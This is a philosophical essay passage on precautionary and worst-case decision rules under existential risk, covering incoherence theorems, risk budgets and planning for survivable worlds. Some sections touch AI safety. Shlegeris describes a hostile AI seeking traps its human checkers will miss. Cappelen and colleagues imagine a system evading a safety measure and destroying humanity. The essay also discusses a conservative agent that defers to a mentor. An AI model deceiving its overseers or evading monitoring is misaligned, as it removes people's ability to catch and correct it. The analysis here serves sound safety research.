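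Jonas seems to have been telling people how to act. The objection would be strong if he had been telling them what to believe. He wrote that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*), and he thought it would be very unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards because things had turned out well. A regulator can base an emissions limit on the worse forecast while the scientists who made both forecasts go on weighing them evenly.

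An awkward consequence of Jonas's defence of the alarmists is that if people heed a prophecy and nothing happens, they can't easily tell whether they averted a disaster or were never in danger. So a successful precaution can make a testable hypothesis untestable, and supporters of the precaution can count every year without a disaster as a success. Jonas's rule also needs some limit on which prophecies it covers.

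The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to supply limits in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). Drawing on John Rawls, he argued that maximin is reasonable when four conditions hold:

- Nobody can know the probabilities of the outcomes, or any knowledge of them is extremely insecure.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
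- The threats are in some adequate sense realistic.

Gardiner thought his conditions fitted insurance and climate change, and so captured what people already find sensible about precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes this and claims that a few ordinary navigation practices fit our intuitions better. Even if Gardiner is right about his cases, an untestable extinction hypothesis meets his conditions less easily than one might expect.

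A hypothesis can be untestable and still have a known probability. If a machine tossed a fair coin and sealed it in a vault for a century, nobody could check the result, but everyone should have a credence of 0.5 in heads. Physicists could argue for bounds on the danger from colliders without testing it directly. The probability of extinction by AI comes closer to being unknown, because there is no record of systems more capable than people and the theoretical arguments conflict.

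How much people care about gains above the guaranteed minimum depends on the precaution, so the hypothesis alone can't meet that condition. Few people would much miss the $200 it costs to move the valuables. A family without electricity cares a great deal about what it would lose under an immediate ban on fossil fuels. Someone who reorganises her whole life around an extinction hypothesis gives up things that matter to her, such as a career or a home. The condition therefore favours hedges that require giving up little and counts against most conditional policies.

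Extinction is an unacceptable outcome if anything is, but maximin supports a precaution only if it rules extinction out. Most precautions only make extinction less likely. Extinction is then the worst outcome whether or not people act, and acting adds a further loss, so a strict maximin chooser does nothing, as in Hansson's lake example. A defender of the precaution has to argue that it lowers the probability of extinction, which requires maxmin expected utility or some other rule that uses probabilities.

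Worst-case rules depend on belief most openly when they require threats to be realistic. The philosopher David Resnik, who defends his own precautionary principle, tries to avoid this by separating plausibility from probability. He counts a threat as plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as an analogy with known cases or a good fit with accepted theory. People can therefore find a threat plausible while thinking it will almost certainly never happen. Strangelets would pass this test, but the pencil would not. However, analogy and fit with theory are also reasons to raise one's credence. A threat with more of this support is usually more probable too, so Resnik's test mostly spares people from putting a number on their judgement.

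Together, the conditions justify maximin for a fairly narrow class of extinction hypotheses. Each hypothesis must have a serious argument behind it and no usable probability, and there must be an affordable measure that would eliminate the danger.

### A pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised AI agent that follows a worst-case rule. The agent tries to collect reward from an environment it doesn't fully understand. It starts with a credence in each of many world-models, which are complete hypotheses about how the environment responds to its actions, and updates these credences by Bayes' rule. Before each action, it takes the most probable models in order until their combined credence exceeds a chosen threshold, β. It scores each plan by its lowest expected reward under any of those models, then follows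 the plan with the highest score. If four models have credences of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and β is 95%, the agent considers the first three and ignores the last. It sometimes hands the decision to a mentor, who might be a human.

The main safety theorem covers any event that has never happened, provided that a computer could recognise it within certain limits. Designers need not be able to describe the event themselves. For any such event, they can set β close enough to 1 to make it as probable as they like that the agent will never be the first to cause it, although the mentor still might be.

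The proof relies on an untestable catastrophe hypothesis. For any event E, one of the models on the agent's list matches the real world until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before E can distinguish this model from the true one, so the ratio of their credences stays fixed. If β is high enough, the catastrophe model stays among those the agent consults, and any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses something else or asks the mentor, even though its credence in the catastrophe model may be minute.

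How small the credence can be depends on β. By the theorem, the chance of failure is at most (1 − β) divided by the agent's initial credence in the catastrophe model. If that credence is one in a million and the designers want at most a 1% chance of failure, they can leave out at most one part in 100 million of the agent's total credence. So the rule depends on belief here too, since a hypothesis with too little credence drops off the list.

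The theorem covers welcome events as well as disasters, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid every unprecedented harm will also tend to leave unprecedented benefits to its mentor. Still, Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. For example, if the mentor chooses heads or tails with equal probability, and heads earns twice the reward, the agent learns to favour heads. The proofs assume that the agent's list includes the true world, and they apply to an idealised agent that no computer could run in full.

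### Why AI researchers assume the worst

AI safety researchers also assume the worst about their own problems. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) complained that they confuse several different reasons for doing so, a mistake he noticed after making it himself.

Two of his reasons do involve expecting trouble. The first is that the researchers may face an opponent. If ten people check a hostile AI system's plans for hidden traps, the system will look for a trap that all ten will miss, so it doesn't help that most possible plans are harmless. The second is that the researchers may be drawing from a pool that is mostly bad. If most of the systems that a training process could produce had dangerous goals, it would probably produce a dangerous one even without an opponent. The two reasons call for different answers to someone who says the danger is far-fetched. One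 rare flaw may be enough for disaster against an opponent, but when drawing from a pool, the risk depends on how common the flaws are. If half the possible systems were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be about half.

Shlegeris uses cryptography to illustrate a different reason for assuming the worst. People who design codes assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although they know that usually nobody is listening. A code that is secure under this assumption is secure in every easier situation, so they don't have to estimate how common eavesdroppers are. Similarly, a safety researcher might assume that she has no tools for looking inside an AI system because she wants a method that would work without them, even if she agrees that the assumption is too pessimistic. The argument fails if the assumption makes the problem impossible to solve, or if the solution requires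 far more resources than one that would work in the likely cases.

Another of Shlegeris's reasons is that many small dangers can add up. He thinks it unlikely that a terrorist will infiltrate the team that labels an AI system's training data, but he can think of perhaps a hundred stories that are about as plausible. If each independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming true, the chance that at least one would come true would be about 9.5%. So it can make sense to work on preventing each one while thinking that it probably won't happen.

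He also mentions that project planners tend to be too optimistic, which is a reason to correct a forecast, and that effort may do more good in worlds that are worse than expected. Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft, suggested sorting the list by two questions: when to believe things will go badly, and when to concentrate on the cases where they do. A cryptographer who assumes an eavesdropper has answered only the second question. If she learned that nobody had ever intercepted a message on her network, she would have no reason to redesign the code, but she might reasonably stop paying guards to watch the cables.

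## Can a policy of putting survival first be made consistent?

People who fear for humanity's future often want a firmer rule than these, one that puts survival first by refusing any act that makes a catastrophe more likely, whatever else the act offers. A person can follow such a rule without believing in a catastrophe, since it only requires comparing how likely each act is to cause one. But Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argued that no precise rule of this kind is consistent with other conditions that a reasonable rule should meet.

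Peterson calls an outcome "fatal" if it is bad enough to trigger the precautionary principle. He proved two theorems, and Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, gives a plain version of the second. It uses four conditions:

- Precaution. If one act is more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, and the fatal outcomes are equally bad, the safer act is better.
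- Dominance. An act is better if it does at least as well as another in every possible state of the world and strictly better in one.
- Total order. A person can compare any two acts, and her preferences are transitive, so if she prefers x to y and y to z, she prefers x to z.
- Archimedes. If the non-fatal outcomes get worse, some fall in the chance of a fatal one makes up for it exactly. For example, if a drug became more likely to cause a fever and less likely to cause only a headache, some reduction in the risk of death would make it as attractive as before.

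No set of preferences can meet all four. The conflict arises because the altered drug is less likely to kill, so Precaution requires it to be better than the original, not equally good. Peterson concludes that we should give up Precaution.

### Swapping two disasters

Supporters of precaution replied that people need it most when they can't rank every probability or compare every value. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, therefore proved both theorems again without assuming that people can do either. He assumes only that a person facing a set of options finds at least one of them acceptable, even if she can't say which of two events is more likely or whether one act is better than another.

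Stewart's version of the first theorem needs just two conditions. The precautionary condition applies to a choice between two acts. If one is more likely to be fatal, it is unacceptable, and if both are equally likely to be fatal, both are acceptable. The other condition, covariance, applies to an act that is more likely to lead to a worse outcome than to a better one. If we swap the circumstances in which those two outcomes occur, we get a new act, and in a choice between the original act and the new one, only the new one is acceptable.

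Consider two plans for a dangerous technology, with invented probabilities:

| | Event 1 (3%) | Event 2 (1%) | Neither (96%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan Y | Everyone dies | Half of humanity dies | No disaster |
| Plan X | Half of humanity dies | Everyone dies | No disaster |

Each plan has a 4% chance of a fatal outcome, so the precautionary condition makes both acceptable. But X is Y with the two disasters swapped, which lowers the chance of extinction from 3% to 1%, so by covariance only X is acceptable. Stewart's proof has the same structure but uses no numbers, and it requires only that Event 1 be more likely than Event 2.

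The weak point is the clause about equally likely acts. Stewart grants in a footnote that a supporter of precaution might reject it and let other considerations decide such cases. I think this is the right reply. Suppose a person minimises the total chance of a fatal outcome and breaks ties by choosing the act with the higher expected value. She satisfies covariance, keeps the rest of the precautionary condition, and picks X.

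She still has a problem if she counts several kinds of disaster as fatal. If X's chance of killing half of humanity rose from 3% to 3.1%, X's total chance of a fatal disaster would be 4.1%. She would then have to choose Y, tripling the chance of extinction to avoid an extra 0.1% chance of a lesser disaster. She could prevent this by counting only extinction as fatal.

Treating extinction as the single worst outcome is not enough to avoid the theorem, however. Stewart's proof uses two fatal outcomes, but a similar argument works with one. Suppose two plans each carry a 1% chance of extinction. One has a 60% chance of prosperity and a 39% chance of poverty, and the other reverses those figures. The full precautionary condition makes both plans acceptable, while covariance allows only the first. She again has to give up the clause about ties.

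### Is it irrational to refuse a trade?

The second theorem attracted most of the criticism. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, objected that the theorem compares outcomes people have already listed, though precaution matters most when they can't list them. Damage to the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons, for example, came as a surprise. Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, replied that the theorem assumes nothing about what the decision-maker knows and requires only that the outcomes could be ranked, perhaps with more information. The objection matters less for an extinction hypothesis, since anyone who has stated one has already listed extinction as an outcome.

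Boyer-Kassem also argued that Peterson's formal version of precaution gives bad advice because it considers only the most likely fatal possibility for each act. In his example, a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant must choose between two methods. Method Y kills the team in one situation, which has a probability of 20%. Method X kills it in nine situations, each with a probability of 5%, for a total of 45%. Peterson's version recommends X because 5% is less than 20%, even though X is more than twice as likely to kill the team. Peterson replied that the nine situations are better described as one, but Boyer-Kassem wanted a general reason for preferring that description, since the nine might involve different devices exploding. His example does not affect Stewart's version, which adds up the probabilities of all the situations that lead to the same outcome and covers only acts with one catastrophic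 outcome each.

The deepest disagreement is about Archimedes. Boyer-Kassem thought Archimedes begged the question, because the point of calling an outcome fatal is that ordinary benefits can't make up for it. In *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), he wrote of someone who accepts precaution and rejects Archimedes: "The person is just being inconsistent with something she does not adhere to". He also doubted that anyone could extend the theorem to values that people can't compare. Peterson had suggested a rule for such cases, that a person who may choose one of two incomparable options may also choose the other.

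Stewart shows that this rule can fail. Suppose a government may rank three policies by either of two values. From best to worst, the first value ranks them X, Y, Z and the second ranks them Z, Y, X. X and Y are incomparable, and the government may choose X because it is best by the first value. But Y isn't best by either value, so there is no good case for choosing it. Stewart's own theorem doesn't need such a rule. It replaces Archimedes with the claim that at least one pair of acts meets certain conditions. Both acts have the same possible outcomes, none of which is negligibly unlikely and exactly one of which is catastrophic. One act is sufficiently more likely than the other to lead to the catastrophe, but it is still acceptable.

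This claim is inconsistent with even a mild precautionary principle, one that forbids an act only when it is "sufficiently" more likely than the alternative to be catastrophic. The theorem covers extinction because it concerns acts with a single catastrophic outcome. But its proof takes only a few lines, since one condition forbids exactly what the other permits. Boyer-Kassem is therefore right that the theorem doesn't prove that someone who refuses all such trades contradicts herself. She does have to refuse every one of them, though, because her principle fails if even one is acceptable.

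### What absolute priority costs

A lexical rule compares acts by their chance of extinction and uses everything else only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by the next. Such a rule can be consistent. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) offer a lexical model of precaution that includes ordinary expected utility theory as a special case. A lexical rule also avoids one difficulty with Pascal's infinite reward. It ranks a measure that certainly takes effect above one that depends on a coin toss, because the first lowers the chance of extinction by twice as much.

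The trouble is that a government following the rule would have to adopt a measure that lowered the probability of extinction by one in a trillion, even if it halved everyone's income for ever. Expected value would matter only when two acts carried exactly the same chance of extinction, which would almost never happen. Building a hospital or a railway uses engineers and money that could have gone to watching for asteroids, so it probably changes the chance of extinction by a minute amount. The government would have to judge the railway by that change alone, ignoring what it did for passengers unless that also affected humanity's survival.

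Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, notes that most defenders of precaution reject absolute priority, and he thinks it conflicts with ordinary attitudes too. He wrote that people support research on artificial intelligence, although many scholars have warned that it could end in catastrophe, because they expect benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and better diagnoses. This shows that people accept some risk of catastrophe for such benefits, but someone who puts survival first could answer that they shouldn't. She would then have to say the same about many smaller trades, including the railway.

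Stefánsson also answers the objection that nobody can say exactly how much benefit makes up for a greater risk of catastrophe. A supporter of trade-offs only has to accept that some benefit is large enough. People can often make such judgements even about values that have no common measure. Someone who can't compare a life with slightly more freedom to one with slightly more pleasure may still see that much more pleasure is worth a little less freedom.

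### Small risks that add up

A natural compromise is to put survival first but ignore very small risks. Stefánsson proved that this causes problems whether people ignore small differences in risk or all risks below a fixed threshold.

Suppose a government ignores differences in extinction risk of less than 0.1 percentage points. It can adopt ten projects one after another, each of which brings large benefits and adds 0.02 points of risk, and at every step it prefers to go ahead. Together, though, the ten projects add 0.2 points, which is too much to ignore, so it prefers its starting position to the one it has reached. Its preferences are circular, and anyone able to offer it the right sequence of exchanges could charge a small fee for each and return it to the start with less money.

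A fixed threshold avoids the circle but has the same weakness as Buffon's cut-off, because risks that are each below it can exceed it together. If the threshold is 1 in 1,000 and each of twenty agricultural chemicals has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, a government would approve each chemical on its own. But it would forbid all twenty together, even if they don't interact. As Stefánsson says, a regulator would have to consider at once every chemical that anyone might ever submit for approval.

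No regulator can do that, but one could set a total risk budget and count each chemical's risk toward it. This would keep the combined risk below the threshold, but once the budget ran out, the regulator would have to reject a very useful chemical because ten less useful ones had been approved earlier. To use the budget well, the regulator would have to compare benefits per unit of risk from the beginning, which is the kind of trade-off that putting survival first was meant to exclude.

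### Precaution as a tie-breaker

Stewart prefers to weigh trade-offs first and apply precaution afterwards. A person starts with a range of probabilities she can't rule out. She keeps only the acts that have the highest expected value under at least one of them. If several acts remain, she chooses among them by maxmin expected utility, the worst-case rule described above.

In the earlier example, the precaution was worth taking at any probability above 2.5%. If her range of probabilities runs from 0.1% to 10%, doing nothing is best below 2.5% and the precaution is best above it, so both options pass the first stage. The worst-case rule then selects the precaution. If the range stops at 2%, the precaution isn't best at any probability in it, so she drops it at the first stage.

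Stewart's rule differs from a pure worst-case rule when different acts go wrong in different circumstances. Suppose nobody has any idea whether a scheme to cool the planet would avert a disaster or cause one. Going ahead loses 100 units if the scheme would cause a disaster, and refusing loses 100 if it would have averted one. Each loses nothing otherwise. A reduced scheme loses 60 either way. Someone following a pure worst-case rule would choose the reduced scheme, but Stewart's rule excludes it because, at every probability, one of the other two options has an expected loss of 50 or less. Tossing a coin between those two would also have an expected loss of 50 whether the scheme would avert a disaster or cause one, so the exclusion is hard to fault if only expected losses matter. A person who wanted above all to avoid losing 100 would object, since both remaining options risk it.

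The order of the two stages matters a great deal. Stewart notes that strong supporters of precaution will want to reverse it, avoiding catastrophe first and maximising expected utility second, which again gives survival absolute priority. Others will dislike both orders, because a very large gain in safety seems worth some loss in expected value, and a very large gain in expected value seems worth some loss in safety. He knows of no precise and coherent rule that captures this view. His own rule suits a person who admits that her evidence leaves the question open, but it gives survival no special weight for someone whose evidence settles the question.

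Peterson's alternative is almost the reverse of acting without believing. He would use precaution to guide beliefs and leave decisions to the ordinary rules. In 2006, six healthy volunteers in a London drug trial received a new antibody, TGN1412, at almost the same time and became critically ill. Peterson argues that the organisers would have staggered the doses if they had believed that the drug was dangerous until someone showed otherwise. But they didn't need that belief. They had little to lose by waiting to see how the first volunteer reacted, so even a low credence in a severe reaction was reason enough to wait. Peterson's proposal would also make the organisers' beliefs less accurate whenever a new drug was probably safe.

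### Several catastrophes and one budget

A person who adopts one catastrophe as her premise has a clear but expensive programme, but adding a second can make her premises inconsistent. If a plague will end humanity in five years, an asteroid can't end it in fifty. The first premise implies that she should spend all her money on vaccines and none on telescopes, and the second implies the reverse. Some policies would also undo each other, as when one hypothesis requires cooling the planet artificially and another requires a ban on doing so.

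A decision-maker can still put survival first if she applies the rule to all the dangers together. *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023), by Daniel Steel and Paul Bartha, uses a lexical model to work out how to divide resources among several catastrophic risks. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (2025), by Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, derives the best division for a simple case and tests whether people find it.

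In their model, several independent dangers each threaten extinction. Let s be the present chance of surviving one of them, and a the amount by which that chance would rise if the whole budget went to it. If a share v of the budget goes to each danger, the chance of surviving them all is

(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × (s₃ + a₃v₃)

Because the chances of survival are multiplied together, the value of an improvement depends on its proportional size. Raising one chance from 4% to 9% is worth more than raising another from 40% to 80%, because the first more than doubles the product and the second only doubles it. The best policy is to spend first on the danger with the lowest ratio of s to a. That ratio rises as the chance of surviving that danger improves, and once it matches the ratio for the next danger, the money should go to both.

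Suppose the budget is $100 million and there are three dangers:

| | Present chance of survival | Chance if it gets the whole budget | Best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger 1 | 20% | 60% | $87.5 million |
| Danger 2 | 50% | 90% | $12.5 million |
| Danger 3 | 80% | 90% | $0 |

The best allocation gives humanity a 24.2% chance of surviving all three dangers, compared with 17.6% for an equal split and 8% if nobody spends anything. The same spending raises the chance of survival by as many percentage points for Danger 2 as for Danger 1, but Danger 1 gets seven times as much money because humanity is less likely to survive it.

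Elga and colleagues asked people in the United States to imagine directing an organisation that works to reduce existential risks. In each of six problems drawn from a set of 120, participants divided $100 million among three unnamed dangers. In the first experiment, 783 people completed the task and passed an attention check. In the second, 797 people saw the same problems described in terms of the chance of avoiding each disaster. Another 492 people also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance, which gave them the crucial ratio almost directly.

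Participants spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured evenness by entropy, which is 0 if one danger gets everything and about 1.10 for an equal split. Entropy averaged 1.03 for the participants' allocations and 0.83 for the best ones. This comparison may exaggerate the mistake, because it seems to use the average allocation for each problem. If half the participants gave everything to one danger and half to another, the average would look balanced even though no individual's allocation was.

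Their other finding doesn't have this weakness. People gave more to dangers that money could reduce, as they should, but took too little account of how likely humanity was to survive each one. In a simple formula fitted to their choices, the effect of money had about four-fifths of the weight it should have had, and the present chance of survival had only about a quarter. Showing some people the multiplying factor didn't help, and 59% of them failed the attention check, compared with about a third of the others.

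The participants were members of the public dealing with abstract dangers, and the model assumes that each extra dollar does as much good as the last. Real projects usually have diminishing returns, which would make a more even split a smaller mistake. Still, the experiments give a reason to distrust intuition when comparing precautions one at a time. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with its estimated reduction in overall risk.

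Because the chances of surviving each danger multiply, nobody can work out the value of a precaution from one hypothesis alone. A measure that raises the chance of surviving an engineered disease from 80% to 90% adds ten percentage points to humanity's chances if there are no other dangers. If the other dangers leave only a 10% chance of survival, it adds only one point. A person who deliberates without using her credences can't do this calculation.

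### Plans that people abandon

Someone who uses a worst-case rule can also come into conflict with herself over time. For example, suppose an official has a credence of 2% in a terrorist plot to release an engineered disease. The losses are the same as in the earlier example: 100 units if the plot is real and she does nothing, 22 if it is real and she takes the precaution, and 2 if she takes the precaution and there is no plot. She is about to meet an informant, whose report about the plot will be right 80% of the time if he is honest and wrong 80% of the time if he works for the terrorists. She has no idea which he is, so she allows for every probability that he is honest, from 0 to 1.

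Before the meeting, she compares four plans:

| | Expected loss if he is honest | Expected loss if he isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, whatever he says | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Take the precaution, whatever he says | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Take it only if he warns her | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Take it only if he reassures her | 3.3 | 1.1 |

Under maxmin expected utility, she should plan to do nothing, because that plan has the smallest worst-case expected loss. Then he warns her. If he is honest, the probability of a plot is now about 7.5%, and if he isn't, it is about 0.5%. She judges each act by its worst case, which is an expected loss of 7.5 for doing nothing and 3.5 for the precaution. So she abandons her plan and takes the precaution.

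She would have done the same if he had reassured her, since a reassurance from a liar is as alarming as a warning from an honest man. So she takes the precaution whatever he says, with an expected loss of 2.4 instead of 2, which is worse under every probability she admitted before the meeting, and she could have foreseen this. Statisticians call this dilation: a definite probability becomes a range whatever the news.

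This problem is especially likely with untestable hypotheses, because there is little real evidence about them but plenty of leaked memos and rival experts whose reliability nobody can judge. A government that assumed the worst about each of these separately could end up taking new precautions after both good and bad news.

Siniscalchi's remedy for the urn also applies here. Before the meeting, the official can sign an order that nothing will change on this informant's word alone, which keeps her expected loss at 2. She can still see him, and the order needn't cover other sources. If she knew that an informant was honest, her best plan would be to act only on a warning, with an expected loss of 1.1, and she would be willing to carry it out whichever way he answered.

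The order will be uncomfortable to obey after a warning. A colleague who hears about the 7.5% will ask why a decision made last week should outweigh what they know today. Her best answer is that they have learned nothing about whether the informant is honest, and that they would have been just as alarmed by a reassurance.

The conflict comes from her range of probabilities, and giving survival priority would not cause it on its own. An official who thought the informant equally likely to be honest or not would still have a credence of 2% after hearing him. Even if that official cared about preventing extinction above everything else, his message would give her no reason to change her plan.

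## Should you plan for the worlds in which your actions can still matter?

An official who fears an engineered disease has to ask how likely it is, how much harm it would do, and how much difference she can make. The difference she can make may depend on which version of the threat is real. Suppose she considers three possible worlds. In the safe world, nobody can make such a disease. In the doomed world, it spreads before anyone notices, and no preparation helps. In the contested world, early detection might stop it, and extra effort would raise humanity's chance of survival from 50% to 55%.

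| | Probability | Survival without the effort | Survival with it | Contribution to the overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe world | 60% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Doomed world | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Contested world | 10% | 50% | 55% | 0.5 points |

The effort raises humanity's overall chance of survival from 65% to 65.5%, and the whole half-point comes from the least likely world. In general, each scenario's weight in a decision is

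probability of the scenario × difference the act makes in it

When the official decides what kind of effort to make, she can therefore reason as if she were in the contested world, even though she would bet nine to one against it. She should prefer better detectors to more vaccine if they would do more good there. This works only if her options do equally well in the other worlds. If the vaccine would also save lives in an ordinary epidemic, she has to consider the safe world too. She also can't take the contested world for granted when deciding how much to spend, because she would then value the effort at five points of survival, ten times what it is worth.

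Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) applies this rule to the arrival of AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It multiplies the probability of each possible date by "leverage", the expected impact of a strategy if AGI arrives then. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives before 2030, and safety work would do three times as much good if it does than if it arrives later. The later dates still carry more weight, at 0.8 (0.8 × 1) compared with 0.6 (0.2 × 3). The Effective Altruism Forum's version of the note, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, adds that people trying to improve the future must also allow for the chance that AI systems take over anyway. The same improvement is worth twice as much if humanity has an 80% chance of keeping control as it is with a 40% chance.

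### Dignity and outs

In April 2022, Yudkowsky published an essay announcing "death with dignity" as his institute's new strategy. He thought humanity had almost no chance of surviving advanced AI. People who believe that may stop trying, since doubling a chance of almost zero leaves it at almost zero. Yudkowsky suggested that they aim to raise the log odds of survival, which he called dignity. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and each doubling of the odds adds the same amount of dignity. Improving the odds from 1:1,000 to 1:500 therefore adds as much dignity as improving them from 1:1 to 2:1, although the first raises the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points and the second by almost 17.

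This measure helps someone who is unsure how bad things are. Suppose she is 90% confident that the odds of survival are 1 to 1,000, but sees a 10% chance that she has misunderstood the problem and the odds are even. Work that doubles the odds in either case raises the overall chance of survival by about 1.8 percentage points, and 95% of that gain comes from the possibility that she is wrong. Yudkowsky hoped for a surprise of this kind, and argued that people who had kept working on the real problem would be best placed to use it.

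Maximizing log odds is a bad final goal, though, because it can mean choosing a lower overall chance of survival. A gamble that is equally likely to leave the chance of survival at 0.1% or 1% gives an overall chance of 0.55%. That is better than a guaranteed 0.5% chance, but the gamble has lower average log odds. Yudkowsky agreed that in the long run people should aim to raise the probability itself, but defended log odds as a guide to small steps while success is unlikely.

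In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish (2022) accepted the strategy but disliked its name, which made him think of terminally ill patients. He preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an "out" is a card that could still save a losing player. Suppose a player will lose next turn unless she draws one particular card from the forty left in her deck. She should play this turn as if that card were on top, although the chance is only 2.5%, because if it isn't, she loses whatever she does.

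The player can safely do this because she knows what is in the deck, and because a heavy defeat is no worse for her than a narrow one. Ladish acknowledged that the world is more complicated than the game, and that people might have to spend most of their time looking for outs. Some of his readers thought this made the phrase a bad guide. One warned that people never know all their outs, and may ruin some they haven't noticed while pursuing the one they have. Another pointed out that a player might survive because the next few turns went better than she feared, in which case she should strengthen her position generally.

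These readers seem right if many of the outs are unknown. Suppose twenty unforeseen developments each have a 1% chance of making survival possible. A capable team with a one-in-five chance of exploiting any of them would add about four percentage points to humanity's chances, while a team perfectly prepared for just one would add one point.

### Planting trees anyway

*Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* (2026), by a former employee of Yudkowsky's institute, recommends choosing many ordinary actions for their value in futures where you survive. The writer and their spouse sold their OpenAI shares in 2025, mostly because they expected the shares to be worthless in most worlds where they would still be alive in 2040.

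Some invented figures show how this can make sense. Suppose an AI company has a 50% chance of succeeding, in which case its shares rise tenfold, but success has a 90% chance of leading to human extinction. If the company fails, the shares are worthless and everyone lives. On average, a dollar of shares becomes five dollars. But the owner will be alive to spend the ten dollars in only 5% of cases, so to her the shares are worth 50 cents. A dollar in cash is worth 55 cents, because she has a 55% chance of being alive to spend it.

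The writer also planted avocado pits in 2023, although avocado trees take about a decade to bear fruit. Someone who plans for survival ignores the doomed world, as the official does, but still cares about the safe one. In the official's example, a tree would bear fruit for someone in the 65% of futures where people survive, while her extra effort matters only in the contested 10%, and she could sensibly both plant the tree and make the effort.

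The writer looked into biological risks for the same kind of reason as the official. These risks made up only a few percentage points of the writer's expected future, but one person might plausibly affect them. That turned out to be less plausible than the writer had hoped. The writer doesn't claim that survival is likely, and plays a lot of video games partly because a benefit that arrives in twenty years is worth less if nobody may be there to receive it.

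### What the survivable worlds assume

People planning for a contested world need some idea of what would make survival possible there. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if one of the premises is false, and the paper describes four main ways that could happen.

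| Survival story | How humanity survives | Main difficulty | What the story calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough | Rapid progress, with plenty of money and talent behind it | Very little, beyond work on lesser harms |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Each developer gains by continuing | Using accidents to win support for a ban |
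| Alignment | Powerful systems have goals that lead them to spare humanity | People and AI systems compete for resources and control | Better training methods and cooperation with AI systems |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Small risks add up over thousands of years | Monitoring and the prevention of accidents |

If AI reaches a technical plateau, humanity is safe, so the likelihood of a plateau has little bearing on how to prevent extinction. The best policy can be the opposite depending on which of the other stories is true. Cappelen and his co-authors imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety measure stops it, so nobody feels the need to ban further development. In 2040 a stronger system evades the measure and destroys humanity. Without the safety measure, the loss of the city might have led to a ban.

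They think people who put their hopes in a ban should prepare to make use of accidents, though they don't conclude that people should let cities burn, since preventing a particular accident may hardly affect the chance of a ban. People hoping for a ban may also have reason to prefer making companies pay for accidents afterwards to licensing AI systems in advance, because licensing prevents more accidents. Someone who relied on oversight would want to prevent as many accidents as possible.

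Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The chance of destruction is 6.25% if each story has a 50% chance of coming true, and about 66% if each has a 10% chance. One of their imaginary forecasters gives a technical plateau 10%, a ban 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%, which makes the chance of destruction 21.6%.

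On the same figures, raising the chance of alignment by five points would lower the chance of destruction by about 2.2 points, compared with 1.8 for oversight and 1.4 for a ban. An equal improvement therefore helps most in the story that is already the most promising, because a single success is enough. In the model that Elga and colleagues used, humanity had to survive every danger, so the money went first to the weakest point. But five points may be much harder to gain in one story than in another, which could easily reverse the order.

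The probabilities can also change quickly. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, has cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he thinks current methods will be enough. But the article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Someone who gives each story a weight can respond to such news by shifting effort from one to another.

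### When convenient assumptions multiply

In his essay, Yudkowsky criticized a tempting argument for acting on an improbable hypothesis. A planner considers an unwelcome possibility, decides that everyone is doomed anyway if it is true, and assumes that it is false. Yudkowsky thought that people who do this once keep doing it and lose track of how many such assumptions they have made, when they could reasonably make only one. If a plan rests on five independent assumptions, each 40% likely, the chance that they all hold is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The planner may find each assumption reasonable and not notice how unlikely the world she is planning for has become.

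The plan may still be right even though its five assumptions have only a 1% chance of all holding. The card player was right to rely on a 2.5% chance because she knew she would lose in every other case. The planner has to ask whether humanity needs her assumptions to hold in order to survive, or whether only her own plan needs them. If humanity can't survive unless all five hold, nobody can do better than 1%, and she is right to work within them. If only her plan needs them, a different plan might succeed in worlds where some of them are false. For example, a plan that needed a single 40% assumption, and had just a 5% chance of working if it held, would give humanity a 2% chance of survival.

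Ladish made a similar argument in reply to Yudkowsky. He rejected assuming "comfortable improbabilities", but thought it legitimate to work on something that has to go right in any successful plan, even if the other parts will probably never work out. The assumptions may also be less independent than they look. If all five would hold whenever AI developed slowly, and slow development had a 40% chance, the planner's world would have a probability of at least 40%.

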